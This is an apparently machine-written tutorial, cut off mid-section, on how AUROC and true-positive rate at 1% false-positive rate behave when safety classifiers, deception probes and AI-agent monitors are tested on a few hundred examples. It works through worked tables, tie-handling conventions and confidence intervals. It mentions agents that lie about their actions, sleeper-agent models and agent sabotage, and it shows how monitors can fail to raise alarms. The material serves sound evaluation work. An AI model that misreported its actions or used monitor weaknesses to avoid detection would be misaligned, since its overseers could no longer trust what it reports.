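# AUROC and true-positive rate at low false-positive rate when a safety classifier is tested on a few hundred examples

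## Scores, thresholds and the two numbers usually reported

A safety classifier is a program that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI system and determines whether to raise an alarm. Harmful-prompt filters check for requests such as help with a cyberattack. Deception probes are small models that check a language model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) for signs that its answer is deceptive. Agent monitors track the actions of a model that carries out tasks on a computer.

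Researchers test a classifier on labelled examples, often only a few hundred. They tend to report the AUROC, the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, or both. The AUROC summarises how well the classifier's scores separate harmful examples from benign ones. The true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate is the share of harmful examples the classifier catches when it may flag at most 1% of benign ones.

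### From a score to an alarm

Most of these classifiers give each example a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the developer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for cyberattack requests at Google DeepMind that works this way. If the probe's score exceeds the threshold, the system can stop the model from continuing its reply.

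A positive is an example the classifier should flag, such as a harmful prompt or a deceptive answer. A negative is one it should leave alone. The evaluation set has n1 positives and n0 negatives. The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of positives that score above the threshold. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that score above it. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, so a developer who lowers it to catch more harmful examples usually gets more false alarms as well.

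The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold, and the AUROC is the area under that curve. The area is also the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, which is how Bajwa and Poesio (2026) define AUROC in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. Ties count as half. A classifier that scores at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that scores every positive above every negative has an AUROC of 1.

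The TPR at 1% FPR is the height of the ROC curve at an FPR of 1%. The evaluator finds the lowest threshold that flags no more than 1% of the negatives and reports the TPR there. *WaveDetect* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, gives the same definition with a stricter limit of 0.1%, as TPR(τ\*) subject to FPR(τ\*) ≤ 0.001, where τ\* is the threshold.

Ten examples are enough to work all of this out by hand. Suppose that five positives score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and that five negatives score 0.70, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Four thresholds give four points on the ROC curve:

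| Threshold | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.35 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% |

The AUROC is calculated by comparing every positive with every negative, which makes 25 pairs. The three highest positives each score above all five negatives, which accounts for 15 pairs. The positive at 0.60 scores below the negative at 0.70 but above the other four, and the positive at 0.40 scores above three. The positive therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 0.88. If the positive at 0.60 had scored 0.70 instead, its tie with the top negative would have counted as half a pair and raised the AUROC to 0.90.

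AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the top score from 0.95 to 950 would leave it at 0.88. The count of 22 wins is also the Mann–Whitney U statistic, a much older measure that statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have higher values than another. The lecture slides of the course Introduction to Machine Learning explain the connection.

With the FPR limited to 1%, the classifier can't flag any of the five negatives, because a single false positive would make the FPR 20%. The threshold therefore has to be 0.70, the highest negative score, which gives a TPR of 60%. The TPR would be the same for any FPR limit below 20%.

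### Why a low false-positive rate matters

Half the examples in an evaluation set may be harmful, but real traffic is almost entirely benign. If 1 in 10,000 messages is harmful, one million messages contain 100 harmful ones and 999,900 benign ones. Suppose, generously, that the classifier catches all 100.

| FPR | Benign messages flagged | Harmful share of all flagged messages |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 0.1% |
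| 1% | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9.1% |

Even at an FPR of 0.1%, ten out of eleven alarms are false. The FPR would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be genuine.

A base rate of 1 in 10,000 is realistic for some harms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The estimate was 0.07% for users active in a given week, so the base rate depends on whether one alarm refers to a message, a whole conversation or a person. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early cancerous changes in the oesophagus, warns that a low FPR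 can still produce a prohibitive number of false alarms when disease is rare.

Deployed systems can operate at an FPR well below 1%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that an earlier version of their jailbreak defence refused 0.38% of production traffic, and that this and the computing power it needed limited where the company could deploy it. Their newer system flags 0.05%. These are shares of all traffic, but they are close to the FPR when nearly all traffic is benign. A 1% FPR, which research papers commonly use as a strict operating point, would therefore be about twenty times too loose for the newer system.

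But how low the FPR needs to be depends on what happens after a flag. In an intermediate design, Cunningham and colleagues let a first classifier that used little compute pass about 10% of traffic to a second that used more, because a flag at the first stage only triggered a closer look. When Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold, they weighted false alarms on ordinary benign traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, but weighted false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks less heavily than misses. Anthropic was much more willing to accept false positives on biology. It launched its model Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting many false positives, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic.

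### Where the reporting habit came from

Privacy researchers argued explicitly for the TPR at a low FPR before alignment researchers adopted it. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) examines attacks that try to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Most earlier work had judged such attacks by accuracy or AUROC. Carlini and colleagues argued for the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% or less, and noted that low-FPR objectives were already typical in areas of computer security such as spam filtering and malware detection.

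They argue that attacks with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in the harm they do. For example, one attack might identify a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guess at random on everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time on any user. Their average accuracy is the same, but the first is a serious breach of privacy for the people it identifies, while the second is practically useless. AUROC does not solve this problem, because it averages over every FPR, including rates above 50% that no attacker would accept.

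Real attacks followed the same pattern. A simple one guesses that an example was in the training data if the model predicts it unusually well. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, this attack was right about 60% of the time, but its TPR was 0% at an FPR of 0.1%. Another attack was right only 53.5% of the time but had a TPR of 2.2% at the same FPR. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended plotting the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which stretch out the low-FPR end, with the TPR at a single FPR as an optional summary.

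The recommendation reached alignment research through a post on the forum LessWrong, *PSA*, whose author had a background in differential privacy (a mathematical approach to limiting what data releases reveal about individuals). The post responded to Anthropic's April 2024 work on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. Simple probes detected these models' switch to bad behaviour with AUROCs above 99%. The author pointed out that AUROC was little help in deciding whether a new probe was better when so many values were already near the maximum. Readers could estimate the TPR at 1% FPR from the published graphs, but not at 0.1%. The author asked alignment researchers to report the TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5% and to plot the ROC curve on log-log axes. A reply under the post provided both for the sleeper-agent probes.

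Privacy research and safety monitoring use TPR at low FPR for somewhat different reasons. A privacy attacker who exposes a few people with certainty has succeeded, even after missing everyone else. But a safety monitor that catches only a few harmful requests has mostly failed, and the main reason to keep its FPR low is the problems false alarms cause. *PSA* linked the two settings by observing, correctly, that rare events matter a lot in both. However, a good privacy attack can have a TPR of a few per cent, and few developers would be content with that from a monitor.

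Safety papers that report the TPR at a low FPR are now easy to find. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), which studies attempts to smuggle instructions into a model's input, reports the TPR at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10%, explaining that benign prompts dominate realistic traffic. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports both AUROC and the TPR at 1% FPR. Its supervised probes all had an average AUROC above 0.96, but within that range the TPR differed by up to 34 percentage points between models. A high AUROC can also accompany a modest TPR at a looser FPR limit. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught 64% of positives at a threshold set for a 5% FPR.

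Neither Carlini and colleagues nor the LessWrong author specified how many negatives an evaluation needs for these figures to be meaningful. This hardly mattered for the privacy work, because the CIFAR-10 experiments had 25,000 examples from outside the training data, so an FPR of 0.1% allowed 25 false positives. Carlini and colleagues also repeated each attack ten times. They ruled out a rival method at an FPR of 0.1% because of a similar limit. It compared each example against only 256 reference models, so it could not be set to any rate below 1 in 256.

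Safety evaluations can be far smaller. One of the deception test sets that Bajwa and Poesio used has 27 honest examples, so one false alarm gives an FPR of 3.7%. At an FPR of 0.001, the strictest on the LessWrong list, a test set needs 1,000 negatives to allow even one false alarm. When only a handful of negatives score above the threshold, the TPR at that threshold is unreliable.

### The population curve and the running example

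Any evaluation involves two ROC curves. The population curve is the one an evaluator would get from an unlimited supply of positives and negatives from the same source, so it is fixed for a given classifier and source. The sample curve is computed from the n1 positives and n0 negatives at hand, and another draw of examples would give a different one. The sample curve is a staircase. As the threshold moves down through the scores, the curve rises by 1/n1 at each positive and moves right by 1/n0 at each negative.

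The same distinction applies to the FPR. If an evaluator sets a threshold so that 1% of the sampled negatives score above it, the nominal FPR is 1%. The true FPR is the rate the same threshold would give on fresh negatives from the same source, and it may differ from 1%.

The running example has 200 negatives and 100 positives drawn from known distributions, so we can see how far a sample's ROC curve strays from the exact population curve. Negative scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and positive scores follow one with the same standard deviation and a higher mean, d. This is the equal-variance model of signal detection theory. Flach (2007), in *UAI’07 tutorial on ROC analysis*, notes that with equal variances a higher score is always stronger evidence for a positive, and the ROC curve has no dents. Real scores seldom fit this model so well, but it makes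 every true value easy to calculate.

The difference between a random positive score and a random negative score is normal, with mean d and standard deviation √2. The positive score is therefore higher with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This probability is the true AUROC, which is 0.95, so d/√2 = 1.645 and d = 2.33.

A standard normal variable exceeds 2.33 one time in a hundred, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a true FPR of 1%. This is also the mean of the positive scores, to two decimal places, so half of the positives lie above it and the true TPR at 1% FPR is 50%.

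In the same way, the population curve gives a true TPR of 85% at an FPR of 10%, 75% at 5%, and 22% at 0.1%. On the million messages considered earlier, a threshold with a true FPR of 1% would catch about 50 of the 100 harmful messages and raise 9,999 false alarms. One with a true FPR of 0.1% would catch about 22 and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

An evaluator with 300 labelled examples can only estimate these true values. With 100 positives and 200 negatives, the sample curve rises in steps of one percentage point and moves right in steps of half a point, so an FPR of 1% means exactly two false alarms.

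## How one or two benign examples set the 1% threshold

### The false-positive rate moves in steps

The sample FPR in the running example moves in half-point steps because, with n0 negatives, it can only be a multiple of 1/n0. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning*, call this step the resolution of the FPR and warn that it is a counting increment and does not measure confidence. The estimate can still be off by more than half a point.

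A 1% limit allows n0/100 false alarms, rounded down.

| Negatives | False alarms allowed | Sample FPR with that many false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 to 199 | 1 | 1% at 100 negatives, 0.50% at 199 |
| 200 to 299 | 2 | 1% at 200 negatives, 0.67% at 299 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

With fewer than 100 negatives, the threshold has to be the highest negative score, as in the ten-example set, so the evaluator would report the same TPR if the limit were 0.1%. This applies to the deception test set with 27 honest examples.

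With 100 negatives, a 1% false-positive limit allows one false alarm. In one comparison, *BioFirewall* (2026) evaluates a screening gate for biological sequences on 100 positives and 100 negatives. With one false alarm, the gate's TPR was 63%, with a 95% interval of 45% to 98% based on resampling clusters of related sequences 2,000 times.

### Changing one example

Suppose that one draw of the running example, with its 200 negatives and 100 positives, has these scores at the top:

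| Negative score | Positive scores between it and the next negative up | Positives above it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.84 (highest) | 30 scores, all above 2.84 | 30 |
| 2.61 | 2.63, 2.65, 2.67, 2.70, 2.72, 2.75, 2.77, 2.80, 2.82 | 39 |
| 2.27 | 2.29, 2.31, 2.33, 2.36, 2.38, 2.41, 2.44, 2.46, 2.49, 2.52, 2.54, 2.57, 2.59 | 52 |
| 2.09 | 2.10, 2.12, 2.14, 2.17, 2.19, 2.21, 2.23, 2.25 | 60 |
| 1.98 | 1.99, 2.02, 2.04, 2.07 | 64 |

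The classifier flags scores above the threshold, so the lowest threshold that flags only two of the 200 negatives is the third-highest negative score, 2.27. This threshold is an order statistic, a value picked by its rank. Of the 100 positives, 52 score above it, so the evaluator reports a TPR of 52% at 1% FPR. The true value is 50%, so the estimate is slightly high by chance. Suppose also that the positive has the higher score in 19,000 of the 20,000 positive-negative pairs, which makes the sample AUROC 0.950.

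The next table shows the effect of changing a single example. An "ordinary" negative here is one that scores 0, below 99 of the 100 positives.

| Change | Negatives | False alarms allowed | Threshold | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2 | 2.27 | 52% | 0.950 |
| Replace the top negative with an ordinary one | 200 | 2 | 2.09 | 60% | 0.953 |
| Add a negative that scores 2.74 | 201 | 2 | 2.61 | 39% | 0.947 |
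| Delete an ordinary negative | 199 | 1 | 2.61 | 39% | 0.950 |
| Delete the top negative | 199 | 1 | 2.27 | 52% | 0.953 |
| Relabel the top negative as a positive | 199 | 1 | 2.27 | 52% | 0.954 |
| Relabel the positive at 2.82 as a negative | 201 | 2 | 2.61 | 38% | 0.946 |

The classifier is the same in every row, yet its TPR ranges from 38% to 60%. Adding one high-scoring benign prompt lowers the TPR by 13 percentage points, and removing one raises it by 8.

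Deleting an ordinary negative lowers the TPR to 39%, even though the classifier gave it a low score, because with only 199 negatives the limit allows one false alarm instead of two. Deleting the top negative leaves the threshold and TPR unchanged, because it removes one false alarm and also reduces the number allowed by one. Both results occur because 200 is an exact multiple of 100. With 250 negatives and the same top scores, the limit would be two before and after a deletion, so deleting an ordinary negative would have no effect. Deleting the top one would lower the threshold to 2.09 and raise the TPR to 60%.

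These jumps are large because the threshold falls where the positives are most crowded. Near the mean positive score of 2.33, there are about 40 positives per unit of score. The top negatives are far apart by comparison, and the gap of 0.34 between 2.27 and 2.61 contains 13 positives. The jumps would be smaller for a much better classifier. If the true AUROC were 0.999, the same model of the scores would give a true TPR of 98% at 1% FPR, and only about two positives would fall in that gap.

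The 1% threshold depends only on the three highest-scoring of the 200 benign examples. The other 197 could have any scores below 2.27 and the TPR would still be 52%.

AUROC uses all 200 negatives. Each negative appears in 100 of the 20,000 positive-negative pairs, so changing one negative's score can change the AUROC by at most 1/n0, or 0.005. The AUROC still has sampling error, but no single example can change it much.

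### Conventions that disagree on the same data

So far, the TPR at 1% FPR has meant the highest TPR at any threshold whose FPR is at most 1%. The *Sensitivity At Specificity* page in the documentation for TorchMetrics, a Python library, describes an equivalent calculation using specificity, which is 1 minus the FPR.

Other evaluators use the attainable FPR closest to 1%, even if it exceeds 1%. The full test set in *BioFirewall* has 362 negatives, so three false positives give an FPR of 0.83% and four give 1.105%. *BioFirewall* reports a TPR of 72% at four false positives, although a strict 1% limit would have allowed only three.

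A third approach is to use the 99th percentile of the negative scores as the threshold. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) did this for probes and monitors that detect sabotage by AI agents. The percentile usually falls between two scores, and NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, offers nine rules for placing it, plus some older variants. By default, NumPy takes the value at rank 0.99 × (n0 − 1) + 1, counting from the lowest score. With 200 negatives, that is rank 198.01, just above the third-highest score.

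Some code instead draws straight lines between points on the ROC curve and reads off the TPR at 1% FPR. The result depends on which points the code keeps. With 199 negatives, an FPR of 1% falls between one false alarm (0.50%) and two (1.005%). If the code keeps every corner of the staircase, the curve is flat there and the TPR is 39%. If it keeps only the highest TPR at each FPR, the line climbs from 39% to 52% between those two points, and the TPR at 1% is just under 52%.

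Here are the results for the original 200 negatives, and for the 199 that remain after deleting an ordinary one:

| Convention | TPR, 200 negatives | TPR, 199 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Highest TPR with FPR at most 1% | 52% | 39% |
| Attainable FPR nearest to 1% | 52% | 52% |
| Linear interpolation, every corner kept | 52% | 39% |
| Linear interpolation, highest TPR at each FPR | 52% | 52% |
| 99th percentile, NumPy's default rule | 52% | 52% |
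| 99th percentile, "median unbiased" rule | 43% | 43% |
| 99th percentile, "Weibull" rule | 39% | 39% |

Every figure in the 200-negative column is based on exactly two false alarms. Any threshold from 2.27 up to just below 2.61 flags the same two negatives, but the number of positives flagged falls from 52 to 39 across that range. On the ROC curve, the range is a vertical line at an FPR of 1%. *Coordinates of a ROC curve*, the manual page for the widely used R package pROC, specifies the top of the line, where the most positives are flagged, when several points match. The default percentile rule also sets a threshold near the top. The median-unbiased rule, which NumPy's documentation describes as probably the best when the distribution is unknown, sets the threshold at about 2.50 and loses nine detections.

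Interpolation may also produce a point that no threshold achieves. When pROC interpolates, it returns a missing value for the threshold. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) found interpolated rates in all 21 published configurations of a guardrail that checks AI agents' replies for copied text. Applying the stated thresholds directly changed the FPR in 19 configurations, and at least one of FPR and TPR in all 21.

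The FPR also depends on whether the code flags scores equal to the threshold. According to scikit-learn's documentation, the common Python function *sklearn.metrics.roc_curve* counts scores at or above the threshold as flagged. A system that works this way with a threshold of 2.27 will flag a third negative, for an FPR of 1.5%. Xiao avoids the problem by setting the threshold to the next number the computer can represent above the chosen score.

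Some functions save memory by trying only a fixed grid of thresholds. In a TorchMetrics example with four scores, the exact method gives a TPR of 100%, while a grid of five thresholds gives 67%. The Keras function described in *Computes best sensitivity where specificity is >= specified value* uses 200 thresholds by default. That may be enough for well-spread scores, but it can be too coarse if the highest scores are close together.

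### Tied scores

Language models are often used as judges, reading a transcript and giving it a whole-number score. Suppose that such a judge scores the 200 negatives and 100 positives from 0 to 10:

| Judge's score | Negatives | Positives | FPR if the judge flags this score and above | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 48 | 2.5% | 48% |
| 9 | 6 | 17 | 5.5% | 65% |
| 8 | 9 | 11 | 10% | 76% |
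| 0 to 7 | 180 | 24 | 100% | 100% |

The evaluator can flag all the examples scored 10 or none of them, so no threshold gives an FPR of exactly 1%. The TPR is 0% under the strict definition, and also 0% at the nearest attainable FPR, which is 0%. Linear interpolation gives a TPR of 19%, two-fifths of the way from 0% when none of these examples are flagged to 48% when all are. The judge could achieve 19% on average only by flagging a random 40% of them.

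With a percentile threshold, the true-positive rate and FPR depend on whether the code flags scores equal to the threshold. The 99th percentile of the negative scores is 10. Flagging only scores above 10 catches no positives, while flagging scores of 10 or more catches 48% of them at two and a half times the intended FPR.

Code that sorts the examples and works down the list can give any answer from 0% to 48%, depending on whether the tied negatives or the tied positives come first in the file. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on checking the reliability of language-model judges, warns that when a cutoff falls inside a group of tied scores, breaking the tie by sort order makes the reported number depend on an implementation detail. A function by Melis, in *Source code for secml.ml.peval.metrics.c_metric_tpr_at_fpr*, has a built-in example that shows an extreme case of interpolation, with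 one positive and three negatives that all score 0. A cutoff can only flag all four or none, but the function returns a TPR of 50% at an FPR of 50%.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found many tied scores when they had language models rate how suspicious each step of a coding agent's work was, from 0 to 100. One model, Nemotron-3 Ultra, gave the maximum score to 1.03% of 43,846 benign steps when monitoring its own episodes. A 1% limit allows 438 false alarms, about a dozen fewer than the number of tied steps. Even the highest threshold would have exceeded the limit, so the monitor never raised an alarm at 1% FPR, despite an AUROC of 0.866. On the same steps, a probe with continuous scores caught 66% of the harmful ones.

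GPT-6.1 Sol had the same problem with all three agents it monitored. It gave the maximum score to between 4.6% and 11.9% of benign steps, counting those where the request was refused or blocked, yet its AUROC was between 0.924 and 0.957. Another monitor, on a different agent, also had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 42% of harmful steps at 1% FPR. Sol needed scores that distinguished between its most suspicious cases. More benign examples would not have helped, because the share tied at the maximum score would stay about the same.

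Ties can also make a threshold stricter than intended without anyone noticing. Xiao set a threshold just above the fourth-highest of 192 benign scores, which allows up to three false alarms. The guardrail flagged none of those 192 replies, and the same thing happened with replies from a second model. This is possible only if the four highest scores were identical.

Scores with many decimal places can bunch together as well. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested a guard model whose scores were so close to 1 that the 1% threshold was within 10⁻⁸ of 1. Numerical noise changed some verdicts between runs, so they ran the guard three times and took the majority verdict.

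### Two evaluations from October 2026

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that mislead users about what they have done, for example by reporting that they deleted some emails when they deleted none. The paper trained linear probes to detect this from an open-weight model's activations as it processed the record of each task. One probe was for outright false claims, one for concealment and one for evasive wording. A combined detector raised an alarm if any of the three probes crossed its threshold.

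| Detector | Positives / negatives | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 2% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 37 / 295 | 0.979 | 0.189 (7 of 37) | 0.568 (21 of 37) | 1.000 (37 of 37) |
| Combined | 39 / 293 | 0.943 | 0.179 (7 of 39) | 0.359 (14 of 39) | 0.744 (29 of 39) |

The false-claims probe misses 30 of the 37 deceptive tasks at 1% FPR and none at 5% FPR. Those 30 all score between the two thresholds, so a modest shift in the 1% threshold would change the reported TPR a lot. Under the equal-variance model, an AUROC of 0.979 would give a much flatter curve, with a TPR of 71% at 1% FPR, 79% at 2% and 89% at 5%.

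The comparison is only rough, because the two rates in the table have different units. Zhang and colleagues set the FPR per neutral turn, a single step of the agent's work, but calculated the TPR per task, and the share of benign tasks with at least one false alarm can be much higher than 1%. If they had counted at most one false alarm per task, the 295 negatives would have allowed two false alarms at 1%, five at 2% and fourteen at 5%. They conclude that detection is sensitive to the operating threshold and that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a high TPR at a low FPR. Both conclusions are fair, but the 18.9% itself deserves little weight because there are so few examples.

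Karne and Balaji studied robots that carry out spoken-style instructions and cannot refuse them. They added a harmful reason to ordinary kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove. The reason was implied, stated as a fact or announced bluntly, and each harmful instruction had a harmless counterpart. To see whether probes on the models' activations could pick out the harmful instructions, they trained the probes on all but one task and tested them on the one left out.

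Each of these training rounds, or folds, had only 40 to 47 negatives for setting a 1% threshold. Karne and Balaji point out that the threshold was therefore effectively the highest negative score, so it depended on which negative happened to score highest. They call the thresholds noisy and the resulting detection rates "indicative only".

In one fold, the highest-scoring negative for Prismatic, a vision-language model, scored just 0.0009, so almost any new instruction could exceed it. On the held-out task, the probe flagged 6 of 10 harmless instructions at a nominal FPR of 1%. The researchers marked Prismatic's results as not comparable with the rest.

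They also tested off-the-shelf text guards, setting the thresholds on 71 benign robot instructions. One false alarm in 71 is 1.4%, so a strict 1% limit would have allowed none. They allowed one, then tried allowing two. The table gives the leak rate, which is the share of 175 runs in which the guard did not flag the instruction and the robot completed the harmful task.

| Guard | Implied harm: one false alarm | Implied harm: two false alarms | Harm stated as fact: one false alarm | Harm stated as fact: two false alarms |
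|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75% | 70% | 19% | 14% |
| WildGuard | 58% | 50% | 46% | 31% |
| Qwen3Guard | 90% | 61% | 85% | 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 81% | 73% | 56% | 39% |

Allowing one more false alarm barely affects Llama Guard 3, but Qwen3Guard goes from missing most of the instructions with harm stated as fact to catching most of them. AUROC on those instructions was 0.99 for Qwen3Guard and 0.98 for Llama Guard 3, so it does not reflect this difference. When Karne and Balaji resampled the benign instructions as well as the harmful reasons, the 95% interval for Qwen3Guard's 85% leak rate ran from 5% to 98%.

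## The true false-positive rate behind a nominal 1%

In the running example, changing one test example moved the threshold between 2.09 and 2.61, while the sample FPR stayed at or below 1%. The negative scores follow a standard normal distribution, so the true FPR is 1.8% at a threshold of 2.09, 1.2% at 2.27, and 0.45% at 2.61. On the million messages considered earlier, a threshold of 2.09 would raise about 18,300 false alarms and one of 2.61 about 4,500.

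An evaluator with real data doesn't know how the scores are distributed, so they can't look up these rates. The likely gap between the true FPR and 1% depends on whether the evaluator fixed the threshold before seeing the negatives or used them to choose it.

### A threshold fixed in advance

Suppose that the developer has already set the threshold on a calibration set, which is a set of examples kept apart from the test data. Each test negative then has the same probability p of causing a false alarm, where p is the true FPR. If the negatives are independent, the number of false alarms follows a binomial distribution:

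P(k false alarms) = C(n0, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n0 − k)

Here C(n0, k) is the number of ways to choose k negatives out of n0. With a threshold of 2.33 in the running example, p is 1%. An evaluator who drew 200 negatives would see no false alarms 13% of the time, one 27%, two 27%, three 18%, and four or more 14%.

An evaluator who knows the number of false alarms can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, to estimate a range for p. The upper limit is the value of p at which the probability of getting the observed number of false alarms or fewer is 2.5%. The lower limit is the value at which the probability of getting that number or more is 2.5%. Two false alarms in 200 give a 95% interval of 0.12% to 3.6%. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) points out that the method uses exact binomial probabilities, so its guarantee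 holds at any sample size.

The upper limit on the true FPR is easiest to calculate when there are no false alarms. If the true FPR is p, the chance of no false alarms in 100 negatives is (1 − p)^100. This falls to 5% when p is 2.95%, so the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of negatives gives nearly the same answer. A classifier with no false alarms on 100 benign prompts could therefore have a true FPR of about 3%, three times the nominal 1%. On the deception test set with 27 honest examples, no false alarms would only rule out rates above about 10.5%.

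The lower limit in such a case is always zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the interval to the rate of harmful outputs and treats the zero lower limit as a weakness, because harmful outputs may be too rare to appear in the sample. For an FPR, the upper limit is usually the one that matters.

*MEMSAD* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned entries in an AI agent's memory, describes an evaluation that sets the threshold on 200 benign samples and measures the FPR on 1,000 others, with a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0 to 0.4%. Because the 1,000 samples did not influence the threshold, this is a valid confidence interval for the FPR at that threshold.

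### A threshold picked from the same negatives

Most evaluations that report the TPR at 1% FPR pick the threshold from the test negatives, so the sample FPR is 1% by construction. Any other draw of 200 negatives would also produce two false alarms, barring ties, but with a different threshold and a different true FPR.

The distribution of the true FPR can be calculated exactly. Suppose the threshold is the r-th highest of n0 independent negative scores, and the classifier flags only scores strictly above it. The sample then contains r − 1 false positives.

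For each negative, let u be the share of fresh negatives that would score higher. A random negative has a 10% chance of being in the top 10% and a 1% chance of being in the top 1%, so u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if the scores are continuous. The r-th highest score has the r-th smallest u, which is the true FPR of a threshold set at that score.

The r-th smallest u is at most p whenever at least r of the n0 values are at most p. Each value has probability p of being that small, so the binomial distribution applies again:

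P(true FPR ≤ p) = P(at least r successes in n0 trials, each with probability p)

This formula defines the Beta(r, n0 − r + 1) distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. Its mean is r/(n0 + 1). *FARE* (2026), which presents a way to check that an image generator is the one its provider certified, derives the result in the same way. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) states it for outlier detectors in general.

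In the running example, r is 3 and n0 is 200, so the true FPR follows a Beta(3, 198) distribution. Its mean is 3/201, or 1.5%, and 95% of draws fall between about 0.3% and 3.6%. The true FPR exceeds 1% whenever fewer than three of the 200 negatives score above 2.33. The binomial probabilities of zero, one and two such negatives add up to 68%, so the true FPR would exceed the nominal 1% in about two in three evaluations. It would exceed 2% in nearly one in four.

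The average is above 1% because the evaluator lowers the threshold as far as possible without causing a third false alarm.

The error shrinks slowly as the number of negatives grows:

| Negatives | False alarms in the sample | Mean true FPR | 95% range of true FPR | Chance that true FPR exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 74% |
| 200 | 2 | 1.5% | 0.3% to 3.6% | 68% |
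| 500 | 5 | 1.2% | 0.4% to 2.3% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.1% | 0.6% to 1.8% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.8% to 1.2% | 53% |

Bates and colleagues note that the relative spread is roughly proportional to 1/√(n0 × α), where n0 is the number of negatives and α is the target FPR. Halving the spread therefore takes four times as many negatives, and a stricter target needs more negatives to keep the same relative spread. *FARE* uses 10,000 negatives, but for a target of 0.1% the true FPR can still be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.17%.

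The formula does not depend on the classifier. An excellent probe and one that assigns random scores would have the same distribution of true FPRs if the evaluator set both thresholds at the same rank.

An evaluator who ignores all this and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval from the two false alarms will still get the right upper limit, 3.6%, because both calculations use the same point on the Beta(3, 198) distribution. But the interval's lower limit, 0.12%, is lower than necessary, and the sample rate of 1% is a poor central estimate of the true false-positive rate, which averages 1.5%.

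More general bounds can be far too loose at this sample size. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) suggests calibrating its safety detector with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error of an estimated distribution at all thresholds at once. The procedure adds √(log(2/δ)/(2m)) to the nominal FPR, where m is the number of calibration negatives and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 200 negatives and a δ of 5%, this adds 9.6 percentage points to the nominal 1%, so the procedure guarantees only that the true FPR is below 10.6%. The Beta distribution gives an upper limit of 3.1% for the same threshold at the same confidence.

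### How often the usual rule meets its target

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested the usual rule by simulation, using a set-up much like the running example. Scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with mean 0 for negatives and mean 2 for positives. Each dataset had 1,000 points, about half of them negatives. For each one, the researchers chose the lowest threshold with a sample FPR of at most 5%, then calculated that threshold's true FPR from the known distribution.

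In 1,000 repetitions, only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%, as the Beta distribution predicts. With exactly 500 negatives, the rule would meet the target 45% of the time, and slightly more often when rounding down leaves some slack.

Five-fold cross-validation did no better. Tong and colleagues divided the negatives into five groups, measured the FPR in each and chose the threshold from the average. The average over five equal groups is the same as the rate over all the negatives, so this gives much the same threshold. Cross-validation doesn't supply more negatives near the threshold, though it can guard against a classifier that has memorised its training data.

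### Two kinds of guarantee

To keep the true FPR under a limit, a developer has to allow fewer false alarms in the sample than that limit implies. How many fewer depends on whether the limit should hold on average or with high confidence.

These are the options for 200 negatives:

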